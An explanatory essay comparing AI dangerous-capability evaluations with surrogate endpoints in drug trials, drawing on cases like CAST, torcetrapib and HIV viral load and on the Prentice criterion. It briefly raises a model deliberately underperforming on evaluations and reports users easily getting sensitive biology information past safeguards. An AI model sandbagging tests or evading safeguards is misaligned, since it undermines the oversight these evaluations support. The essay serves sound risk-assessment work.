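# When a dangerous capability evaluation can stand in for the real-world harm it proxies

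## What a dangerous capability evaluation measures and what it stands for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or cyber attacks, and some concern large-scale persuasion. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, an early paper on the idea, distinguishes them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model without that inclination can still be dangerous, because it may help a person who intends harm.

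Developers run these tests before they release a model to help them decide who gets access and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), and vetting users. The decision depends on whether somebody will use the model to start an epidemic or shut down a hospital network, which nobody can test directly. Developers use test scores as a stand-in because they can't give the model to would-be attackers and count the victims, and waiting until after release would mean letting the harm happen.

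OpenAI relied on such a stand-in when it was preparing to release its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities after internal evaluations and expert assessments. In the company's policy, "critical" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or restricted access. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first. Outsiders did not yet have the model, so OpenAI could not base this decision on a record of outside attackers using it.

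Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades, and statisticians have developed a theory of when a quick measurement can stand in for a serious outcome that takes longer to observe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies one of that theory's conditions to AI, which is that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the decision concerns. Whether an AI test can meet that condition depends on what the test measures.

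### Four kinds of test

Question benchmarks are the cheapest evaluations to run. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, often with images, and the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Human virologists score 0.221 on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its then strongest model with looser safeguards for vetted users. This is good evidence that the model can answer practical questions that working virologists often cannot, but it doesn't show what a person would manage to do with the answers.

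In an agent task, the model works through many steps, often with software tools. Anthropic uses two such tasks, which cover the design of a process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another of Anthropic's tests, which it plans to drop, asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this result is a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work in a cell, because the automatic grader may reject sound approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus.

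A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. When a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards reached the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test looked saturated and partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated people.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's experts developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2. The chemists disagreed widely, with two finding the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0. The experts can also only estimate how much the model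 adds, because nobody attempts the same task without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, find the same gap in red-teaming generally, where reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

Uplift trials fill that gap. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources, such as the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

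U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it,

so that U = 1 means no help at all. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some worked with several leading models of 2025 and some with the internet alone; ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions. With the models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks where the study had expert scores.

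Because U is a ratio, an increase from 1% to 4% gives the same U as an increase from 20% to 80%, though the difference would matter to an attacker. When the unaided score is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose reading as a sign that the model has made something new possible for that person.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also often did worse than the models did alone, so they were not drawing out the models' full ability. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out that ability. It affects all four kinds of test, so a low score can result from poor elicitation rather than a weak model.

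### From a score to a harm

Between a benchmark score and a catastrophe lie several steps, and it helps to write them down as a chain of five links:

1. The model's score on a benchmark or agent task.
2. Uplift on paper tasks: people with the model answer questions or write plans better than people without it.
3. Success at real but harmless work, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, or breaking into a network built for the purpose.
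4. An attempt by someone who intends harm.
5. The harm.

Before release, evaluators can measure a model's test scores, how much it helps people with written tasks, and how much it helps them with harmless practical work, with each measurement costing more than the last. They can observe real attempts to cause harm only partly, and only after release. A developer can monitor conversations on its own service, but not an attacker who runs stolen or openly published model weights on private machines.

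Catastrophic harm is easy to see when it happens, but its absence is weak evidence about the risk. Kaur works out an example for a test of 520 prompts, where the evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. A run with no harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. Evidence from the world after a release is even weaker. Suppose the question is whether a model has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. By the same formula, one year without a catastrophe would multiply the odds that it has by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

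The inference from score to harm depends on intermediate steps, any of which can fail. Novices may not manage to extract the information a model can provide. A good written plan may also fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did not complete a laboratory workflow significantly more often than novices with the internet alone. And a person capable of causing harm may never try. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models on chemical and biological misuse, states that dangerous capability does not measure realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent and the setting.

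Using a dangerous capability evaluation as a proxy for real-world harm depends on a theory of what stops attackers now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, calls these obstacles bottlenecks. If a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from making a pathogen, then a test of whether the model can supply that skill is relevant to harm. But if experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in another way.

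The obstacles also differ between attackers, so the same score can stand for quite different amounts of danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which AI adds some of the rungs. A model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge. A novice with that explanation would still lack nearly everything else they need, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may lack much less.

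Even a trial that uses harmless work in a real laboratory can overstate or understate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the organisers of a trial remove obstacles that a real attacker would face, because they set the goal and provide the laboratory and the materials. Success in the trial then overstates the danger. A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect and understate the danger.

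### Endpoints in medicine

Blood pressure is a familiar medical example of a proxy. People take pills for high blood pressure mostly to avoid a stroke or heart attack. A trial that waits for strokes needs thousands of patients and several years, whereas a cuff reading takes a minute and a working drug lowers blood pressure within weeks. Stroke is the true endpoint, the outcome the decision is about. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of the true endpoint because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to observe.

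An intermediate endpoint lies closer to the true endpoint. For stroke, an example is a transient ischaemic attack, in which the blood supply to part of the brain fails briefly and then recovers. The patient notices the attack, and it is often a warning sign of a stroke, but it is not itself a stroke. For AI, an intermediate endpoint is a safely observable outcome between the test score and the harm, such as a novice completing a harmless laboratory workflow.

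Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but they need careful validation because a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). Researchers usually guard against this by learning from earlier trials. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the standard situation, in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the true outcome in Study A and want to know whether they can rely on a good surrogate result in Study B.

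Many trials have measured both blood pressure and the health outcomes it stands in for. No AI developer has comparable data on catastrophic misuse, because none has measured both test scores and the number of catastrophes its models caused across a set of past releases. Developers can check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, but that doesn't show whether its scores predict catastrophes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary software products. A test whose grades agree with human judges may still fail to show which changes will help users.

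With the terms in place, the parts of a drug trial line up with the parts of a release decision as follows.

| Drug trial | Release decision |
|---|---|
| Treatment: the drug at a given dose | Access to the model with its safeguards |
| Control group: placebo or usual care | The internet and other tools people already have |
| Patients | People who might misuse the model, from novices to states |
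| Surrogate endpoint: blood pressure | Score on a dangerous capability evaluation |
| Intermediate endpoint: transient ischaemic attack | Success at real but harmless work |
| True endpoint: stroke | Catastrophic misuse |
| Decision: approve, limit or refuse | Release, restrict or withhold |

The treatment is access to a model with its safeguards, not the bare model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the table's terms these are two treatments, so an argument for releasing one does not justify releasing the other. Jin and colleagues similarly found that, among twelve commercial models, those with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent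 questioner.

Evaluators often test the model without its safeguards. Participants in the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version that had none, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it overstates what the public will get if the safeguards hold. Whether they hold requires separate evidence, some of which is worrying. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards on the models they used.

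Evaluators also have to choose what the control group can use. A new model may give large uplift compared with the internet alone, but almost none compared with a rival's model that anyone can already use. If every developer compares its new model with a rival's, each release can look harmless while the help available to an attacker grows year after year.

### Where the match is imperfect

Drug surrogates mostly stand for benefit, though regulators also watch for changes in heart tracings that warn of dangerous rhythms. A company that wants to sell a blood pressure pill has to show that it lowers pressure, and if the trial is too small to show an effect, the pill stays off the market. A dangerous capability evaluation stands for harm, so if "no significant uplift" were enough for release, a developer would do best with a small, sloppy trial that was unlikely to detect any.

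Vaccaro and colleagues want to reverse the usual priorities and guard more against missing a dangerous model than against raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. They ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and for a positive demonstration that any uplift lies within bounds fixed in advance. Their example of such an uplift is fivefold, which seems high, and a trial sized to detect it could easily miss a doubling.

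To support a claim of safety, a test must also show that a model lacks an ability, and tests are poor at this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations set lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Blood pressure readings vary far less with the skill of the person taking them. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is not a concern with blood pressure readings.

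The other mismatch is that people who want to misuse a model can plan how to do it, which diseases cannot, even though bacteria evolve resistance. They can choose the task on which the model helps most and the product with the weakest safeguards, or use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of single models may miss such combinations. An average over a fixed set of tasks is therefore the wrong summary, because attackers are not spread evenly over the tasks.

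Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test for misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Evaluators are probably better at this than amateurs, especially if they have a version without safeguards and the amateurs do not. They may not be better than a state, and theft of the model would remove most of their advantage. Attackers also benefit from time, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release. Developers who follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice therefore leave a margin for such improvement or treat a test result as valid for a limited time.

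## Medical surrogates that misled regulators, and some that worked

Much of the statistical theory of surrogates grew out of drug trials with unwelcome results. In several trials, the drug improved a laboratory measure as intended, but the patients who took it lived no longer than the others or died sooner. In at least one trial, a drug worked very well but did not change the laboratory measure.

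### Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats starting in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats with drugs seemed an obvious way to save these patients, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely before anyone had checked that they prevented deaths.

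The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this surrogate. According to a trial registry entry on Veeva, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 of them. Each patient first took one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) without blinding. Only patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed were then randomised to the drug or a placebo, so the investigators already knew that the surrogate responded in every patient they compared.

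The final report on two of the drugs, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), covers 1,498 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, the kind of death doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart causes killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

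Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. Anyone who had tracked these milder events instead of deaths, on the theory that they come first, would have judged the drugs harmless.

The organisers stopped testing encainide and flecainide in April 1989 and moricizine in August 1991, both times because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved encainide and flecainide before the trial, restricted them to treating life-threatening rhythm disorders. Encainide's maker took it off the market in 1991.

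Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, used CAST and other trials to set out four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome, so changing it changes nothing that matters.
- The surrogate is on one causal path of several, and the treatment leaves the other paths alone.
- The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect.
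- The treatment has effects of its own, which have nothing to do with the disease process it was meant to change.

A real case can fit more than one of these. CAST is usually read as a case where the treatment had effects beyond the one on the surrogate. The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know why the drugs killed people. The common explanation since then is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in muscle that is short of blood. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but their other effects outweighed any good that did. Statisticians call such a result the surrogate paradox.

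A release decision can have similar side effects. Suppose a developer tightens its model's refusals, so red-teamers get fewer dangerous answers from it. If the users who most worry the developer then switch to an openly published model that nobody monitors, they become harder to catch even though the test result has improved.

### Torcetrapib and good cholesterol

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. In late 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors the company was getting ready to apply for FDA approval. Later that week, Pfizer halted development, according to Patient Care, a magazine for doctors.

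*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the "good" cholesterol, was up 72.1%, and their low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the "bad" cholesterol, was down 24.9%. Both changes suggested that patients would have fewer heart attacks. But patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the others, and they died at 1.58 times the rate (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician. The company ran this trial before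 the FDA had approved the drug.

Two separate things seem to have gone wrong. Torcetrapib had effects of its own. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Looking back through their data, Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients whose potassium had fallen more than the median. Blood pressure alone does not explain the deaths, though. Patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality, according to the American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

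The other problem was HDL itself. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, used ultrasound inside the arteries of 1,188 patients with coronary disease and found that torcetrapib raised HDL by about 61% but did not improve the plaque. Another CETP blocker, evacetrapib, lacked torcetrapib's marked effect on blood pressure. In a trial of about 12,000 patients published in 2017, it more than doubled HDL but did not prevent heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Most likely, HDL is mainly a sign of good health and does little to produce it. That would explain why raising it brought no benefit, but not the extra deaths, which would have to come from torcetrapib's other effects.

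A benchmark can be off the causal path in the same way. Scores on written virology questions tend to rise with nearly all of a model's other capabilities, so they will correlate with danger even if a lack of facts isn't what stops attackers. A developer could then remove virology papers from the training data and lower the score without making anyone safer.

### Bevacizumab and tumour growth

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumours grow or the patient dies. Doctors can measure it sooner than overall survival, and treatments given after the cancer progresses do not affect it. It also seems a plausible stand-in for overall survival, because people with advanced cancer mostly die of growing tumours.

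Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2007), Miller, Wang and colleagues randomised 722 patients to paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months, but median overall survival was only slightly longer, at 26.7 months compared with 25.2, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.16).

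The trial could still have missed a modest survival benefit. Patients on bevacizumab died at an estimated 0.88 times the rate of the others, and with 483 deaths a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.74 to 1.05. That range does rule out anything close to the benefit a patient would expect from a doubling of progression-free survival. Bevacizumab also had serious side effects. Of the patients who took it, 14.8% had severe high blood pressure and 1.9% had an interruption of blood supply to the brain, while none of the others had either.

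The FDA gave this use provisional approval in February 2008 under a scheme called accelerated approval. The FDA's *Withdraw Memo* records the condition that the manufacturer, Genentech, submit data from two further trials. Those trials found a smaller effect on the surrogate. In AVADO, which used a different chemotherapy drug, median progression-free survival was 8.8 months with the higher dose of bevacizumab and 8.0 months without the drug, according to CancerNetwork. David Miles, who presented the results, admitted that the investigators had hoped for more but asked reporters to look at the whole curve, on which the risk of progression was 39% lower. That was a fair point, since a median describes only one point on the curve, but it didn't address whether patients lived longer. In November 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval for breast cancer. The drug stayed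 on the market for certain cancers of the colon, lung, kidney and brain, as The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reported.

The split between cancers has some basis in evidence. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an Institute for Progress essay on how surrogates could speed up drug development, reports that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The measure can therefore be worth trusting for a drug in one disease but not for the same drug in another.

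It is less clear why the delay did not lengthen patients' lives. Side effects can explain only a little of this, because 88.8% of the deaths in the trial by Miller and colleagues were from the cancer itself. The trial also found that the drug's effect on progression faded with time. One plausible explanation is that bevacizumab slowed growth that depended on new blood vessels while the cancer kept spreading by other means. In that case, the measure would lie on just one of several causal paths to death.

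An AI evaluation can lead to this mistake when it covers only one route to harm. Suppose new safeguards stop a model from helping with viruses, and the developer concludes that mass casualties have become less likely. If the model still gives good advice on nerve agents, an attacker who cares more about the number of victims than the method can switch to nerve agents.

### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

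In the cases so far, a trial settled or nearly settled the drug's effect on the outcome. But experts argued for years over whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes pill that the FDA approved in 1999, caused any harm.

The ADOPT trial tested three drugs in 4,360 people with recently diagnosed diabetes. After five years, 15% of those on rosiglitazone had lost control of their blood sugar, compared with 21% on metformin and 34% on glyburide. People with diabetes and high blood sugar have more heart attacks, so doctors had some reason to use blood sugar as a surrogate and expect the drug that controlled it longest to protect the heart too.

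In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone with about 28,000 patients. They counted 86 heart attacks on the drug and 72 in the somewhat smaller comparison groups, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). Most of the trials were short and were not designed to count heart attacks. A few more or fewer heart attacks could have changed the result.

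RECORD, a large trial of heart outcomes, followed 4,447 patients for five and a half years on average. Its investigators counted 321 patients with a cardiovascular death or hospital admission on rosiglitazone and 323 on the older drugs, which looks like no difference. Critics objected that patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and that this could have affected which events were counted. Both sides accepted that rosiglitazone roughly doubled the rate of heart failure, because it makes the body retain fluid.

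In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the data from the RECORD trial and got much the same results as the original investigators. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015, by which time few doctors prescribed the drug.

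Rosiglitazone itself clearly causes heart failure. Whether it also causes heart attacks remains uncertain, but it did not visibly prevent them, perhaps partly because blood sugar is a poor surrogate for them. In 2008 the organisers of ACCORD, a trial in 10,251 people with diabetes, stopped an intensive treatment that used whatever drugs were needed to bring blood sugar close to normal. By then, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 of the rest.

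In the same year, the FDA began requiring companies to show, before approval, that a new diabetes drug did not raise cardiovascular risk by more than 80%, and eventually that it did not raise it by more than 30%. In each case, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below the limit, so a small trial with a wide interval would fail even if its central estimate was reassuring. The bounds on uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for AI work the same way.

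The argument over whether rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks lasted more than six years, even though heart attacks are common, hospitals record them, and tens of thousands of patients had taken part in randomised trials. No comparable record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI.

### Interferon gamma and the surrogate that did not move

Chronic granulomatous disease is a rare inherited immune disorder. White blood cells normally swallow microbes and kill them with a burst of reactive oxygen, starting with a molecule called superoxide. In people with the disease, these cells make little or no superoxide, so patients get repeated dangerous infections.

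Interferon gamma is a protein the body uses to activate phagocytes. In *Partial Correction of the Phagocyte Defect*, Ezekowitz, Dinauer and colleagues gave patients two injections of it and reported a partial repair of the defect. The natural next step would have been a small trial with superoxide as its endpoint, since a drug for a disease of missing superoxide ought to restore it. Such a trial would have given an answer within weeks.

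*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) counted infections in 128 patients, with a median age of 15, who were randomised to injections of interferon gamma or placebo three times a week for up to a year. Its main measure was the time to the first infection serious enough to need a hospital stay and antibiotics by injection or drip. Of the 63 patients on interferon, 14 (22%) had such an infection, compared with 30 of the 65 (46%) on placebo. Including repeat infections, the totals were 20 on interferon and 56 on placebo. The benefit did not depend on the patient's age, the inherited form of the disease or the use of preventive antibiotics.

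In the trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, superoxide production did not change significantly. If the investigators had relied on that measure, they would have discarded a drug that cut serious infections by well over half. The FDA approved the drug for the disease, and doctors still prescribe it.

How the drug works is still only partly understood. In *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function*, Ambruso, Briones and colleagues (2025) took blood from nine patients before and after a short course of interferon gamma. In six of them, white cells taken after treatment killed more bacteria in the laboratory. Only three patients' cells made even minimal superoxide after treatment, and the amount was unrelated to how well the cells killed bacteria. The drug also altered the activity of hundreds of genes and raised levels of nitric oxide, which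 can kill microbes too. The sample was small, and killing bacteria in a dish is itself a surrogate for avoiding infection, but the results are consistent with the drug working by some means other than superoxide production, the surrogate measure.

The older test for superoxide may instead have been too crude to detect small gains in 1991. Ambruso and colleagues cite a later study in which a more sensitive test found at least a trace of the oxygen burst in all 227 patients examined. Fleming and DeMets put both explanations in the same category. In either case the drug works and the measure stays flat, so those results alone can't distinguish them.

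In the same study of 227 patients, those whose cells made more residual superoxide lived longer, and the association was strong. Superoxide failed as a measure of this drug's effect even though it is part of the disease mechanism and predicts survival, which is what most people would ask of a good surrogate. A measure that correctly ranks patients by risk can still be useless for judging a treatment.

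The equivalent in AI is an evaluation that shows no change while the risk rises. This failure deserves more attention than the others because a developer would release a model on the basis of a flat result. Suppose a new model scores no higher than its predecessor on virology questions. It might still be much more useful to a novice because it can spot what went wrong in a photograph of a failed experiment, keep a months-long project in order, or persuade a discouraged person to try again. A knowledge test would not measure these abilities. It could also miss a real gain in knowledge because of saturation or weak elicitation.

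Evaluators do not rule this out by ranking many models by benchmark score and finding that the higher-scoring ones are generally more helpful to novices. The study of 227 patients found the same kind of correlation for superoxide. The interferon investigators found the truth because they counted infections in every patient and measured superoxide only as a secondary outcome. By contrast, a developer that pays for a trial with human participants only after a cheap benchmark indicates danger would never discover that the benchmark had missed something.

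### HIV viral load

Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood, is the example that supporters of surrogates cite most often. It came into use after another measure proved disappointing.

Doctors first relied on the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Patients fall ill as the count drops, so a drug that raised it seemed likely to keep them well. The Concorde trial tested this in 1,749 infected people without symptoms. Some started zidovudine, the first HIV drug, immediately, and the others waited until they needed it. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. CD4 counts were also misleading for interleukin-2, an immune-stimulating protein. Two trials published in 2009, with nearly 6,000 patients in total, found that it raised CD4 counts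 substantially but did not prevent AIDS or death.

There was always a stronger causal reason to trust viral load than the CD4 count. The virus causes the disease, HIV drugs work by stopping it from copying itself, and viral load measures the number of copies. Such a drug is therefore unlikely to help patients without lowering viral load. The CD4 count lacked this direct link to the virus, so interleukin-2 could raise it without attacking the virus that was killing the cells.

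Viral load was also strongly associated with survival. Among 1,604 infected men whom John Mellors and colleagues followed in the United States, 0.9% of those with the lowest viral loads died of AIDS within six years, compared with 69.5% of those with the highest. Superoxide had a similar association, so it was more important to test whether treatments that lowered viral load also kept people alive. One such trial, ACTG 320, randomised 1,156 patients to two older drugs with or without indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors. With indinavir, 6% of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% without it, and the changes in viral load paralleled these clinical results. Trials of other drugs had similar results.

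By 2002 the FDA had written the practice into guidance. A company could get provisional approval by showing that its drug suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and full approval by showing it for 48. The longer period guards against misleading early results, because the virus can become resistant and rebound, as it did with zidovudine alone. Viral load does not measure side effects, which for HIV drugs have included severe allergic reactions and liver damage, so companies have to study those separately.

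This success depended a good deal on circumstances. AIDS was killing enough people that trials could count deaths within a year or so, and those counts justified using viral load instead of deaths in later trials. The biology was also unusually simple, because one virus caused the whole disease. An AI evaluation would most resemble viral load if every route to a harm required the same ability and the harm happened often enough to count. Deliberate epidemics are too rare. Some kinds of cybercrime may be frequent enough, but attackers have many ways into a network.

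## The Prentice criterion for a valid surrogate

The superoxide case shows that correlation with the outcome is too low a standard for a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard that most later work either builds on or tries to loosen.

Prentice, a biostatistician in Seattle, wanted a trial of the surrogate to settle whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. By this definition, a measure is a surrogate if a test of "no effect on the measure" is also a valid test of "no effect on the true endpoint". Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, and let f(S | Z) be the distribution of S among people who get treatment Z. The definition is then

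f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Under Prentice's definition, a treatment leaves a valid surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. Prentice excluded the size of the effects from the definition because he thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

The definition of a surrogate includes the treatment, so a measure can be a valid surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a trial that compares blood pressure drugs, but probably not in one that compares cholesterol drugs. Smoking records may be useful for comparing educational programmes that aim to reduce lung cancer, but they are no use for evaluating a pill meant to prevent it.

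### Four conditions

A single trial yields one verdict on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint, and the two may agree by luck. Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so statisticians work with conditions that they can examine within one:

- The treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment changes the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
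- Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Prentice proposed only the conditions on prediction and on "no further difference". Later authors added the other two because a trial in which the treatment does nothing can show little about the surrogate. The addition is awkward because a trial that has already shown an effect on the true endpoint doesn't need a surrogate.

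The Prentice criterion usually refers to the "no further difference" condition, which requires treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value to have the same chance of the outcome. A surrogate fails this condition if the drug has a lethal side effect or a benefit that the surrogate doesn't capture.

One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers wanted to know whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The category "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it hardly ever die of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they had screening. Broadening the category to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

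Evaluators who set a pass mark for a "sound plan" in an uplift trial have the same problem. If the mark is high, some people who fail will still succeed in the laboratory. If it is low, the people who pass will vary widely in ability, and access to a model may change which people pass.

### Why binary endpoints are special

For yes-or-no endpoints, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, treat the conditions as equivalent to Prentice's definition. For other endpoints the two can disagree. The reason lies in a short piece of algebra. If the Prentice criterion holds, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is a sum over the levels s of the surrogate:

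f(T | Z) − f(T) = Σ f(T | S = s) × [f(S = s | Z) − f(S = s)].

If the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged, every bracket is zero and so is the effect on the true endpoint. That holds for any kind of surrogate. The definition also requires the converse, that a change in the surrogate always produces a change in the true endpoint. When the surrogate has only two values, the sum for T = 1 reduces to a product:

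[P(T = 1 | S = 1) − P(T = 1 | S = 0)] × [P(S = 1 | Z) − P(S = 1)].

The left bracket is nonzero if the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the right bracket is nonzero if the treatment changes the surrogate. If both conditions hold, the product of the brackets is nonzero, so the treatment changes the outcome.

With three or more values, gains and losses can cancel. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed this case, with 500 people in each group:

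| Surrogate level | Chance of the outcome, treated or not | People at this level, untreated | People at this level, treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 150 | 250 |
| People with the outcome | | 280 | 280 |

The treatment moves 100 people up from the middle and 100 down. The surrogate meets the Prentice criterion and predicts the outcome well, but the large change in the surrogate leaves the total unchanged. Prentice recognized this possibility and assumed that effects do not cancel exactly, an assumption he called usually harmless but in need of justification. An AI assistant that greatly helped some novices and confused as many others could produce the same pattern.

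The gap between Prentice's definition and the criterion is wider for measurements on a continuous scale. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) showed that for normally distributed endpoints, the definition holds only if the surrogate and the true endpoint are perfectly correlated among people on the same treatment. The criterion requires only a particular ratio between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint.

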